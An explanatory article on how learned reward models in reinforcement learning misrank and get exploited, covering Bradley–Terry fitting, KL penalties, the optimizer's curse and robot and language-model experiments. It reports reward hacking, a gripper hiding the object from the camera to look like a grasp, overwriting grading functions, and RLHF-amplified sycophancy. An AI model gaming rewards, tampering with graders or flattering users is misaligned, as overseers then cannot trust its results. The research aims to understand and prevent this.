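# How Learned Reward Models Are Exploited and Misrank New Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning

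## Learned rewards and the two ways they fail

In reinforcement learning, a model produces some behaviour and receives a numerical grade, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make highly graded behaviour more likely. Researchers call the model the *policy* and the grade the *reward*. A policy's output may be a robot's joint movements, an animated human walk, a video or a written answer. One complete output is called a *rollout*, or trajectory.

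In a computer game, the reward can simply be the score. For other tasks, such as scrambling an egg, no one has written a formula for success, though most people can recognise it. Engineers then fit a *reward model*, a neural network that learns from human judgements to score any rollout, and the policy trains on those scores. People need to judge only a small share of what the policy does. The network scores the rest, including behaviour unlike anything people judged, and the training algorithm uses every score the same way, whether or not there is evidence for it.

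### The training loop

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, set up a loop of three processes that run at the same time. In the first, the policy acts, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm updates it to raise the total reward that the reward model predicts. In the second, the system picks pairs of one- to two-second clips from the resulting rollouts and sends them to a person, who chooses the better clip, calls a tie or marks the pair as impossible to compare. In the third, the system refits the reward model to the comparisons collected so far, and the policy continues training on the revised scores.

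Contractors typically took three to five seconds to compare a pair of clips. On eight simulated robotics tasks, policies trained with 700 human comparisons per task performed nearly as well as policies trained on the task's real reward function. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to make. Results varied more on Atari games. With 5,500 human comparisons, the policy never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to judge. Across the experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the policies' interactions with their environments.

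Language models usually go through the same steps in sequence. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard pipeline, in which annotators compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, engineers fit a reward model to the comparisons, and the policy trains on that model only afterwards. A reward model that receives no new labels while the policy trains is *frozen*. The order of the steps matters because some policies learned bizarre behaviour when Christiano and colleagues stopped collecting labels early.

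### From comparisons to scores

A comparison says which of two clips is better and gives no score for either. To get scores, nearly everyone uses a model that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write r̂(A) for the score that the reward model gives to behaviour A. The model assumes that a person prefers A to B with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{\hat r(A)}}{e^{\hat r(A)} + e^{\hat r(B)}} = \sigma\big(\hat r(A) - \hat r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

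If two behaviours have equal scores, the model predicts that people will split evenly between them. A gap of 2 gives 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88, so the model predicts that 88 people in 100 will prefer the higher-scoring behaviour. A gap of 4 raises that to 98. Similarly, the difference between two chess players' Elo ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

Fitting means choosing the network's weights so that these predictions match the recorded choices. The loss, the quantity that fitting makes as small as possible, is

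$$\text{loss}(\hat r) = -\sum_{(w,\,l)} \log \sigma\big(\hat r(w) - \hat r(l)\big),$$

where each pair holds the behaviour w that the person preferred and the behaviour l that lost. Suppose the model scores A two points above B. If the person also chose A, the pair adds 0.13 to the loss; if the person chose B, it adds 2.13, and the fitting procedure pushes the two scores towards each other. Christiano and colleagues counted a tie as half a vote for each clip. They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the prediction for a gap of 2 from 88% to about 84%.

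The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes no prediction. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and Christiano and colleagues set the mean score to zero. This choice is harmless because shifting every score by the same amount leaves the rankings unchanged.

A more troublesome ambiguity arises when some behaviours are never compared with each other. For example, people might compare two walks with each other and two backflips with each other, but never a walk with a backflip. Adding 10 to both backflips' scores can then rank them above both walks, and subtracting 10 can rank them below, without changing the loss or the predicted probability of any recorded comparison. With a fixed list of items, the scores have definite values (up to the harmless common shift) only if the comparisons link all the items into one connected network, a condition that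 *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) sets out. *ResponseRank* (2025) applies the same reasoning to language models. If annotators compare poems only with poems and code only with code, the data give no basis for comparing a poem with a piece of code.

A neural network can score the poem, the code and a backflip that nobody judged. It is a smooth function of its inputs, so similar inputs tend to get similar scores, which is why 700 comparisons can stand in for a reward function. But the smoothness comes from the network's design and training, and its scores for behaviour unlike any in the comparisons are extrapolations that no human judgement supports. They may be right, but the loss on the training comparisons doesn't measure whether they are.

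### Misranking and exploitation

The *true reward* is what the designers want. They usually can't compute it, so they use a learned substitute. In experiments, researchers represent the true reward with a trusted measure that they keep out of the policy's training. Christiano and colleagues, for instance, hid each Atari game's score from the policy and used it only to measure the result.

A reward model r̂ *misranks* two behaviours A and B when r̂(A) > r̂(B) but r(A) < r(B), where r is the true reward. A model that doubles every true reward does not misrank any behaviours, because their order stays the same.

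Training compares whole policies, however, and a policy produces a mixture of rollouts. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, therefore framed their formal definition of reward hacking in terms of policies. Let J(π) be the average total reward that a policy π collects. In the form that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates, two reward functions are hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains some π and π′ with

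$$J_{r}(\pi) > J_{r}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\hat r}(\pi') > J_{\hat r}(\pi).$$

The definition covers cases that a check on single rollouts would miss. Suppose three rollouts have true rewards of 0, 6 and 10, and the reward model scores them 0, 2 and 10, which preserves their order. One policy always produces the middle rollout, while another produces the worst half the time and the best half the time. Their true average rewards are 6 and 5, but the reward model's averages are 2 and 5, so training on the reward model favours the wrong policy. By the same definition, misranking two rollouts has no effect if no policy that training can reach ever produces them.

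*Exploitation* occurs when a behaviour becomes more common during training because the reward model ranks it too high. The policy does not have to intend this, since an algorithm that makes high-scoring rollouts more likely will favour overrated ones along with good ones.

### Too high and too low

A reward model can misrank two behaviours by scoring the worse one too high or the better one too low. Common algorithms raise the probability of rollouts that score above the policy's current average and lower the probability of the rest, so training tends to make an overrated bad behaviour more common and an underrated good one rarer.

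Both errors can occur in a single task. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) had Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 grade videos of a robot arm that was supposed to pull a drawer open. Google DeepMind trained this vision-language model on robotics data and designed it to estimate progress on physical tasks. One attempt missed the handle and left the drawer shut, and the model gave it 5 out of 5. Another attempt opened the drawer and got 2 out of 5. A policy trained on these scores would get a higher reward for missing the handle than for opening the drawer. The model's written description of the failed attempt includes a grasp and a pull that did not take place, and its description of the successful one ends with the gripper in front of the handle. This model had not learned from Bradley–Terry comparisons, and Lee and colleagues picked the clips to illustrate failures, so the examples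 don't show how often either error occurs.

Someone watching the trained policy has a fair chance of noticing the first error, because the robot keeps missing the handle and the drawer stays shut while the scores remain high. In the training loop used by Christiano and colleagues, human judges would also see such clips and could mark them down. The second error is much harder to notice. As the policy stops opening the drawer in the underrated way, the judges stop receiving clips of that behaviour to compare, so the low score isn't corrected.

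*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) studies this asymmetry in learners generally. Psychologists call it the hot stove effect, in which someone who avoids an option after a bad experience never finds out that the experience was unrepresentative. In one example, a learner twice tries an option whose payoffs have a true mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. If those two payoffs average above zero, the learner tries the option ten more times, and otherwise only once more. Overestimates from early luck are therefore corrected more than underestimates. Across many such learners, the final estimates average −0.14, and 59% are below zero. These learners observe payoffs directly, so applying the result to reward models is an inference, but the condition it requires, that earlier estimates influence what is sampled next, holds whenever the comparisons come from the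 policy's own rollouts. A frozen reward model is worse still, because it corrects neither overestimates nor underestimates.

Comparing a reward model's assessment of success with the success that actually occurs gives a rough way to tell the two failures apart. *SOLE-R1* (2026) makes this comparison in robot experiments where a video-language model is the only source of reward. High perceived success with low true success indicates exploitation, and general-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Gemini failed mainly in this way. SOLE-R1's own failures more often showed low success on both measures, which the paper attributes to rewards too flat or noisy to learn from. That pattern could equally come from a task that is too hard for the policy, or from a reward model that scored every promising attempt too low.

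On the evidence so far, overrating does more damage to the success rate. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, proved a version of this for best-of-N selection, where a policy produces N answers and a yes-or-no reward model picks one that it accepts. Let p be the share of answers that are correct and α the share of wrong answers that the model accepts. If it accepts every correct answer, then as N grows the chance of picking a correct one approaches

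$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,\alpha}.$$

With p at 20% and α at 10%, the ceiling is 71%. Raising α to 30% lowers it to 45%. If the model accepts no wrong answers, the chance of success approaches 100% as the policy produces more answers, even if the model rejects some correct ones. An experiment in *RoboStep* (2026) suggests that wrong acceptances also do more harm than wrong rejections in actual training. Its reward divides a robot task into steps, and a gate decides when each step is complete. With an error-free gate, the policies succeeded 94.0% of the time on simulated tasks. Success fell to 21.8% when the gate wrongly accepted 30% of incomplete steps, and to 66.0% when it wrongly rejected 30% of completed ones.

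Underrating good behaviour also matters. In the robot experiment, a wrongly rejected step leaves the policy where it was, and the next attempt may pass. But when a reward model consistently underrates one kind of behaviour, trying again does not help. The theorem counts every correct answer alike, so its success rate does not show whether some kinds of correct answer are never selected. If a reward model accepts the textbook proof but always rejects a valid proof by an unfamiliar method, selection still approaches 100% success without ever returning the unfamiliar proof. This loss matters most when the goal of training is to find something new.

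### A badly written reward, and tampering

Two related problems produce similar behaviour but need different fixes. One is a hand-coded reward that specifies the wrong objective. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players score by hitting targets along the course. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe a policy that circled in a lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored about 20% more than human players on average, without finishing the race.

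The CoastRunners score worked exactly as its programmers wrote it, so the designers had to change what the reward measured, and more data would not have helped. A learned reward can fail even if the human judgements behind it are perfect. Those judgements are too expensive to collect for every rollout, so a network predicts them instead, and it can be wrong on behaviour that the judges never saw. When a policy exploits such an error, a judge who saw a clip of the behaviour would mark it down. A few well-chosen comparisons may therefore be enough to correct the reward model, provided that someone finds the behaviour to compare.

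The other related problem is *reward tampering*, in which the policy interferes with the machinery that produces the reward. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, limit the term to inappropriate influence on the reward process and exclude the gaming of a reward function that stays intact. *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark of such behaviour in language models, similarly distinguishes gaming the evaluation, such as writing a program that passes an automated check without solving the problem, from tampering, such as overwriting the grading function so that it always returns a pass. Exploitation of a reward model is a form of gaming, because the network runs as built but gives the wrong score. The distinction is less clear in robotics, because Everitt and colleagues also count interference with the information that reaches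 the reward function as tampering. A gripper that happens to hide the drawer from the camera could be classified as either.

### The KL penalty

Since a reward model's scores are least reliable far from the behaviour that people compared, a common precaution is to keep the policy near where it started. In language-model training the starting point is already a capable model. Engineers subtract a cost from the reward that grows as the policy's distribution of behaviour moves away from the starting policy's. The cost uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, hence *KL penalty*. With π for the policy and π₀ for the starting policy, training then maximises

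$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\big[\hat r(\tau)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)}\right].$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's rollouts τ. The second is the average logarithm of how many times more likely each rollout has become since the start. The number β sets the size of the penalty. A rollout that has become ten times as likely contributes log 10, about 2.3, so at β = 0.1 it needs roughly 0.23 of extra reward to offset its penalty. The best policy under this objective is exactly the starting policy reweighted by the exponential of the reward, known as the exponential tilt.

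Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that such restraints are useful in practice because a policy that learns too much from one reward gets worse at things that reward doesn't cover. *Overoptimization* occurs when the reward model's score keeps rising while the true reward stalls or falls. A KL penalty slows that process, but it doesn't depend on whether a change is good. The penalty is the same whether a sound new behaviour or an exploit becomes ten times as likely, and it is largest for behaviour that the starting policy almost never produced.

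## Where misranking enters when a reward model is fitted

A reward model's misrankings arise while the model is being fitted. They come from the choice of rollouts to compare, what people see in the clips, how they answer, and which features the network learns. Any of these can go wrong even when the finished model predicts people's choices well. A KL penalty, applied later when the policy is trained, does not correct the misrankings.

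### Which behaviours people compare

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) showed in simulation how much damage a gap in the comparisons can do. In their Reacher task, a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a patient's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on the patient's arm.

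Each task's hand-written reward served as the true reward. The researchers trained an expert policy on it and produced 324 rollouts of varying quality by replacing some, all or none of the expert's actions with random ones. They compared every pair of rollouts, 52,326 pairs in all, and used the true reward to pick each winner, so the labels contained no human error. They then fitted a Bradley–Terry reward model to these comparisons and trained policy L on that model and policy T on the true reward.

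| Task | Test comparisons ranked correctly | Learned reward, L / T | True reward, L / T | Success rate, L / T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 | 10% / 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 277.2 / 124.0 | −27.4 / 128.9 | 60% / 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47.2 / 248.4 | 1% / 97% |

In all three tasks the learned reward was higher for L, although L was much worse. A weak training algorithm can't explain this, because if training had merely failed to find good behaviour, the reward model would still have scored T higher. The test comparisons came from 60 separate rollouts, but these used the same mixture of expert and random actions, so the high test accuracy did not show how well the model ranked behaviour outside that mixture.

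The Feeding error shows how a gap in the comparisons becomes a wrong score. Nearly all the rollouts approached the patient from the front, where moving the spoon backwards brings it closer to the mouth. The rule "further back is better" therefore fits the comparisons about as well as "closer is better". The reward model learned something like the first rule, so its score kept rising as the spoon passed the mouth and went behind the patient's head. The same mistake would rank good behaviour too low, because a robot that started behind the head would lose reward by bringing the spoon forward to the mouth.

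A comparison can also be uninformative because its two clips are too alike. In the robot-skill experiments in *DAPPER* (2025), GPT-5 estimated the robot's posture in each clip, and a pair got no label if the estimates did not differ significantly. Under the baseline method, nearly half the pairs got no label, and label accuracy was about 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. Choosing pairs that were easier to tell apart improved accuracy by about 20%.

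### What people can see

People judge what the clip shows them. OpenAI's *learning from human preferences* describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its gripper between the object and the camera, which looked like a grasp on video. The researchers solved this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene as visual cues. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) proves that people who see only part of what happened can end up rewarding behaviour that looks better than it is. People can also underrate good work that happens out of view. A second camera might help, but more judges watching the same camera would not.

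Clip length matters too. In the human study for *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), clips of 50 simulation steps were generally too short for people to assess the behaviour. A short clip may end before a slow start leads to a good result. The researchers limited clips to 200 steps because much longer ones tend to make reward learning harder. A single judgement of a long clip doesn't show which moments led to it.

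A reward model can fail because its inputs lack information that the people judging the behaviour can see. Tien and colleagues repeated the Feeding task with the information about the food removed from the network's inputs. With the food information, the policy trained on the learned reward succeeded 97% of the time in this version of the task. Without it, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and success fell to 4%. A policy trained on the true reward reached 99% with the same inputs missing, so the robot could do the task without the food information, but the reward model could not learn what to reward.

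### How people answer

The standard method treats a clip's score as the sum of the rewards at each moment in it, and so assumes that people compare those sums. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people often judge the quality of the decisions instead. They measure this with *regret*, the amount by which a clip's actions reduce the best total reward still available. When actions have predictable results,

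$$\text{regret} = V^*(\text{start}) - \big[\text{reward in the clip} + V^*(\text{end})\big],$$

where V* is the best total reward obtainable from a given situation onwards.

One of their examples compares two clips of a car near a brick wall. Suppose a crash has a reward of −100 and a scrape has a reward of −5. In one clip, the car speeds towards the wall from a safe position, and the clip ends just before an unavoidable crash. The clip's reward is 0, but its regret is 0 − (0 − 100) = 100. In the other clip, the car can do no better than scrape the wall, which it does before getting away. That clip's reward is −5 and its regret is −5 − (−5 + 0) = 0. Most people would presumably choose the second clip. A reward model fitted as if people compare summed rewards can match that choice only by scoring the scrape above the drive towards the wall.

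In a grid-world driving study, Knox and colleagues found that regret predicted people's choices better than summed reward did, and tended to lead to better policies. The regret model relies on people being able to recognise good decisions, which is less likely in an unfamiliar task. Knox and colleagues also proved that unlimited comparisons based on regret are enough to recover a reward function with the same best policies as the true one. Comparisons based on summed reward are not always enough. For example, if people always choose the clip with the higher sum, their choices show how the clips rank but not how much their sums differ.

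People also disagree and make mistakes. For generated video, *Aligning Human Sense* (2026) reports substantial disagreement about complex samples even with several annotators, and finds that training on pairs gets much worse as this noise increases. Label noise may harm the policy without lowering test accuracy. When Tien and colleagues simulated people who chose at random with Bradley–Terry probabilities, test accuracy was at least as high as with error-free answers, but the resulting policies were far worse. In one comparison, the larger of two datasets appeared to give worse results, although slightly under 3% of the labels were wrong in each.

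Collecting more comparisons tends to average out people's random mistakes, but not the habits they share, such as preferring longer answers or choosing a clip because it shows new behaviour. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that reinforcement learning from human feedback greatly amplifies a slight preference for length in the original comparisons.

### Which features the network picks up

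Suppose that people see everything and answer perfectly sensibly. The network may still explain their answers by the wrong feature. A reward model with two inputs is enough to show how. It scores a simulated walker by its forward speed s and its uprightness u:

$$\hat r = w_s\, s + w_u\, u.$$

People compare three behaviours: a fall, with (s, u) = (0, 0), a shuffle at (1, 1) and a brisk walk at (2, 2). Speed and uprightness are equal in all three, so the scores are 0, w_s + w_u and twice that sum. The comparisons therefore determine only the sum of the weights. If people prefer the walk to the shuffle 88% of the time, the shuffle to the fall 88%, and the walk to the fall 98%, the best-fitting sum is 2.

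Now training produces a fast crawl, at (3, 0). Suppose that people in fact value speed and uprightness equally.

| Weights (speed, uprightness) | Fall | Shuffle | Walk | Fast crawl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward (1, 1) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Model A (2, 0) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Model B (0, 2) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

Both models predict every recorded comparison as well as the true reward does, so all three have the same training loss. Model A ranks the crawl too high, above the walk, so training would make the walker crawl. Model B ranks the crawl too low, level with falling over, so training would remove the crawl. Liu and colleagues explain that fitting a linear reward model amounts to a logistic regression on differences in features, and that comparisons can identify only the weight changes that affect the weighted sums of those differences. Here, moving weight from speed to uprightness affects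 none of these sums.

Something other than human judgement then has to determine the weights. A common penalty on large weights would make them equal, which happens to be right in this example. If people cared only about speed, the true weights would be (2, 0), but the penalty would still make them equal. The crawl would score 3 instead of 6 and rank below the walk.

Tien and colleagues' Reacher task has the same structure with more inputs. In the comparisons, states with high reward had slightly higher joint speeds, and the reward model gave those speeds a small positive weight. The trained arm folded up and spun much faster than in any of the comparisons, so even a small weight produced a large score. The reward model had correctly learned that a folded arm is worse than one that reaches the target, but the bonus for spinning outweighed this. Removing the inputs irrelevant to the true reward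 drastically improved performance on Reacher. It did not help on Feeding, where the error was in how the network used a relevant input, the spoon's position relative to the mouth.

In Itch Scratching, the reward model gave too much weight to the movements of the last two arm joints, and the robot turned the end of its arm in circles near the itch. The model also made the same kind of position error as in Feeding. A real scratch requires contact with the right spot, enough movement since the last contact, and limited force. The network's inputs contained enough information to detect a scratch, but it did not learn to do so even with more comparisons or a larger network. Performance improved sharply once the researchers added an input that directly recorded whether a scratch had occurred.

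*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) describes an older experiment in which a network learned a different rule from the true one. The researchers built a small grid world called CoinFlipGoal, in which a goal square appears in one of two corners at random. The true reward is 1 when the agent covers the goal and 0 otherwise. They fitted a network directly to these values, without human comparisons, and it matched them closely. But its output depended mainly on the image after each move, while the true rule also uses the image before the move to locate the goal. The researchers guessed that the network had learned to output 0 if a goal was visible and 1 if none was. Covering the only goal hides it, so both rules give the same answer on every ordinary move. On hand-made images with the goal deleted, the network's output was close to 1, which supported the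 guess.

Michaud and colleagues then tested the network in a world with goals in both corners. Reaching one goal left the other visible, and the network output about 0 when it should have output 1. Elsewhere its output was slightly negative. These values were wrong, but reaching a goal still scored higher than anything else, so the network ranked the behaviours that mattered correctly. Policies trained on it did almost as well as those trained on the true reward. Their example of harmful misranking was hypothetical. If touching an object deleted every goal, an agent following the learned reward would go straight to that object.

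*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the harmful kind of error in simulated tasks where a robot has to handle the larger of two cubes. Within each task, the larger cube had the same colour in every training comparison, so size and colour were as inseparable as speed and uprightness in the walker example. Standard reward models given camera images ranked 83% to 100% of ordinary test pairs correctly, depending on the task. When the researchers swapped the colours, accuracy fell to between 5% and 61%. At 5%, the model nearly always gave the higher score to the robot that handled the wrong cube. Accuracy fell much less, to between 54% and 99%, for models that received each cube's size as a number, perhaps because size is harder to extract from an image than colour.

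### What more data can and cannot cure

More comparisons of the same kind reduce errors that come from having too few. In the walker example, they would give a more precise estimate of the sum of the weights, but even a million of them would not show how that sum is split between speed and uprightness. Comparing the crawl with the walk would separate the two weights. With the true weights, 27% of people should prefer the crawl, while Model A predicts 88% and Model B predicts 2%, so a few dozen answers would be enough to tell the three apart.

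Real features rarely match perfectly, so a larger dataset contains some evidence for telling them apart. If people's answers follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly and the network can represent the true reward, enough comparisons will recover that reward for the behaviour they cover. But *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in a simplified linear setting, the best fit to unlimited comparisons generally gives some weight to features that don't affect quality. This can happen because the preferred options have more of such a feature on average, or because the feature is correlated with one that does affect quality.

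If annotators' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and depend only on true quality, the two contributions in the formula cancel and the irrelevant features get no weight. Correlation with quality alone then causes no lasting harm. But when choices depart from this model, for instance because annotators prefer the longer of two equally good answers, the resulting error does not shrink as the dataset grows. It does harm once the usual relation between the feature and quality changes. In one of the paper's neural-network experiments, accuracy on comparisons with that relation reversed stayed near 25% as the dataset grew.

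The robot experiments fit this pattern, with exceptions. Hwang and colleagues fitted one reward model to two of the cube tasks, using numerical inputs, and increased the comparisons per task from 200 to 2,000. Accuracy with swapped colours rose only from 57% to 69% on the picking task and from 67% to 77% on the placing task. Tien and colleagues increased the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326. Success rose from 6% to 60% in Feeding, but only from 4% to 10% in Reacher and from 0% to 1% in Itch Scratching. Because they compared every possible pair of rollouts, the larger dataset contained only about eight times as many distinct rollouts, so these results understate what the same number of comparisons from more varied behaviour might achieve. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task whose true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, the larger datasets made the learned reward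 roughly agree with the true one.

Other kinds of data have worked better. The larger cube was red in two of Hwang and colleagues' tasks and blue in the other two. A single image-based model trained on all four tasks was 59% accurate on the pulling task with swapped colours, compared with 5% for a model trained only on the pulling task. Adding a stated reason, "the cube is larger", raised the four-task model's accuracy to 98%. Their method splits the network's representation of each clip into a part that matches the wording of the reason and a remainder, and trains the first part to account for the choice. The tasks were simulated, and the researchers' programs generated the choices and reasons.

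Another approach uses *ties*, pairs of equally good answers that differ only in an irrelevant feature. The winner of each tie is random, so any weight on that feature makes the predictions worse. Ties raised accuracy in Moya and colleagues' neural-network experiment from about 25% to about 70%. A few well-chosen ties can be enough. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) picked the ties whose two answers the existing model scored most unequally. On a hotel-recommendation task with the misleading correlations reversed, 500 such ties gave 92.1% accuracy, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ones. However, making ties requires knowing how to change a feature without changing the answer's quality. Correcting for one feature can also shift training pressure to others, as *Reward Bias Substitution* argues, because reward models typically rely on several.

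Tien and colleagues found in a preliminary test that policies still performed poorly when the reward model was also trained on comparisons of the policy's own new behaviour. This seems the most direct remedy, since such comparisons would include the spinning arm or the spoon behind the head. They took ten rollouts from the latest policy, compared them with one another and with the old ones, briefly retrained the reward model and the policy, and repeated this 50 times. A network with dozens of inputs can overrate many different behaviours, so after one is corrected, the policy may simply learn another.

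## What optimisation does with a reward model's errors

A training algorithm can find a reward model's mistakes without searching for them, because any procedure that picks high scores also tends to pick scores that are too high. This happens even when the errors are random and average zero.

### Selection alone

Suppose a policy produces ten equally good rollouts, and the reward model adds an independent random error to each score, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The rollout with the highest score is the one with the largest error, and its score is on average 1.54 too high. With 100 rollouts, the highest score is on average 2.51 too high. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (Cook, 2026) tabulates the expected gap between the highest and lowest of 10 and of 100 such draws, and these figures are half those gaps.

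The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler called this effect the *optimizer's curse* in 2006. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that also covers rollouts of unequal quality. The highest-scoring rollout has a score at least as high as that of the truly best rollout, and a true value no higher than the best rollout's. Its error is therefore at least as large as the best rollout's error, which averages zero. Errors that all the rollouts share do less harm because they don't affect which one scores highest.

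When rollouts differ in quality, selection picks up real quality along with the error. Suppose the true values, like the errors, have a standard deviation of 1. The best-scoring of 100 rollouts scores about 3.55 above average, and on average half of that lead is real. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives a general rule for independent normal errors, in which the real fraction of the lead is, on average, the variance of the true values divided by the variance of the scores. Choosing more selectively then always improves average true quality, though by less than the scores suggest. Errors of this kind can explain a disappointing improvement, but not a policy that gets worse as its score rises. That requires errors that depend on the behaviour in some way or include rare extreme values.

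### The exponential tilt

Reinforcement learning shifts the probabilities of all the policy's rollouts instead of picking one winner. Under a KL penalty, the best possible result is the exponential tilt. To prove this, write the tilt of the starting policy π₀ as

$$\pi^*(\tau) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{\hat r(\tau)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_0}\big[e^{\hat r(\tau)/\beta}\big].$$

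Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$\hat r(\tau) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)} + \beta\log Z.$$

Substituting this for the score in the training objective gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\big[\hat r(\tau)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The KL divergence in the other term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*. The best policy is therefore π\*, the exponential tilt. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives this proof. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the result as a Bayesian update in which the starting policy is the prior and the exponential of the reward is the evidence.

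It is convenient to write λ = 1/β and call it the *tilt strength*. A weak penalty means a strong tilt. If a class of behaviour c, such as all gliding walks, starts with share p₀(c), its share under the tilt is

$$p_\lambda(c) = p_0(c)\,\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{\lambda \hat r}\mid c\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{\lambda \hat r}\big]} \approx p_0(c)\Big[1 + \lambda\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\hat r\mid c] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\hat r]\big)\Big],$$

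where the approximation holds for small λ. Under weak optimisation, then, a class grows if its mean score is above the average of the starting policy's rollouts. It doesn't have to outscore the good behaviour. If most of the starting policy's rollouts are poor, the average is low, and an exploit with a middling score will grow along with the good behaviour.

The relevant average covers only the rollouts that the class competes with, meaning those it can replace. A language model is unlikely to earn a reward by answering a request for a poem with code, so poems compete with other answers to the same request. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) state the rule in this form and test it on robots in *CRITICHACK*.

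Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, applied the rule to a language model's tendency to agree with a user's false belief. They took factual questions in which the user pushes a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers had the higher mean score. They then used best-of-N selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of N answers to each question. As N grew, agreement became more common on those questions and less common on the others, as the rule predicts.

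Mean scores are a less reliable guide when optimisation is strong, because the exponential gives most weight to the highest scores. As an invented example, suppose that correcting answers always score 0.5, while 99 in 100 agreeing answers score 0.3 and the hundredth scores 2. Agreeing answers average only 0.317, so weak optimisation makes them rarer. But at λ = 4 their average weight is 33, compared with 7.4 for correcting answers, so they become more common. Shapira and colleagues point out that rare answers with extreme scores can reverse the direction of training in this way.

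### Five kinds of motion

An invented example shows how the tilt can first improve a policy and then make it worse. A motion generator produces five kinds of movement: a jittery walk, a natural walk, a gliding walk in which the feet slide over the floor, a well-executed cartwheel, and a spin that twists the limbs into impossible positions. Only the natural walk and the cartwheel are good. The reward model gives all rollouts of the same kind the same score. It rates the gliding walk slightly above the natural one and the unfamiliar cartwheel far too low.

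| | Score | Start | λ = 4 | λ = 8 | λ = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jittery walk | 0.20 | 69% | 22.7% | 3.6% | 0% |
| Natural walk | 0.70 | 20% | 48.5% | 56.9% | 23% |
| Gliding walk | 0.75 | 9% | 26.7% | 38.2% | 77% |
| Good cartwheel | 0.30 | 1% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Limb-twisting spin | 0.60 | 1% | 1.6% | 1.3% | 0% |
| **Mean score** | | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| **Share of good motion** | | 21% | 49% | 57% | 23% |

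Each share in the λ = 4 column is the starting share multiplied by the exponential of four times the score, then divided by the total of these products over all five kinds. For the natural walk, the product is 0.20 × e^2.8 = 3.29 and the total is 6.78, so its share is 48.5%.

The average score starts at 0.35. The natural walk, the gliding walk and the spin all score higher, so their shares grow at first. Most of the early improvement comes from removing jitter, which the reward model rightly scores low. But the average rises as the jitter disappears, and each motion's share grows only while its score is above the average. The spin's share starts to shrink just above λ = 4, and the natural walk's at about λ = 8, when the average passes 0.70. From then on, only the gliding walk's share grows. The average score rises throughout, while the share of good motion rises from 21% to a peak of about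 57% and then falls to 23%.

The error that causes the decline is tiny. With a gap of 0.05 between the two scores, a Bradley–Terry model predicts that 51 people in 100 will prefer the gliding walk. A test of the reward model's accuracy would hardly detect the mistake, but at λ = 40 the gap multiplies the odds of gliding over natural walking by e², or about 7.4.

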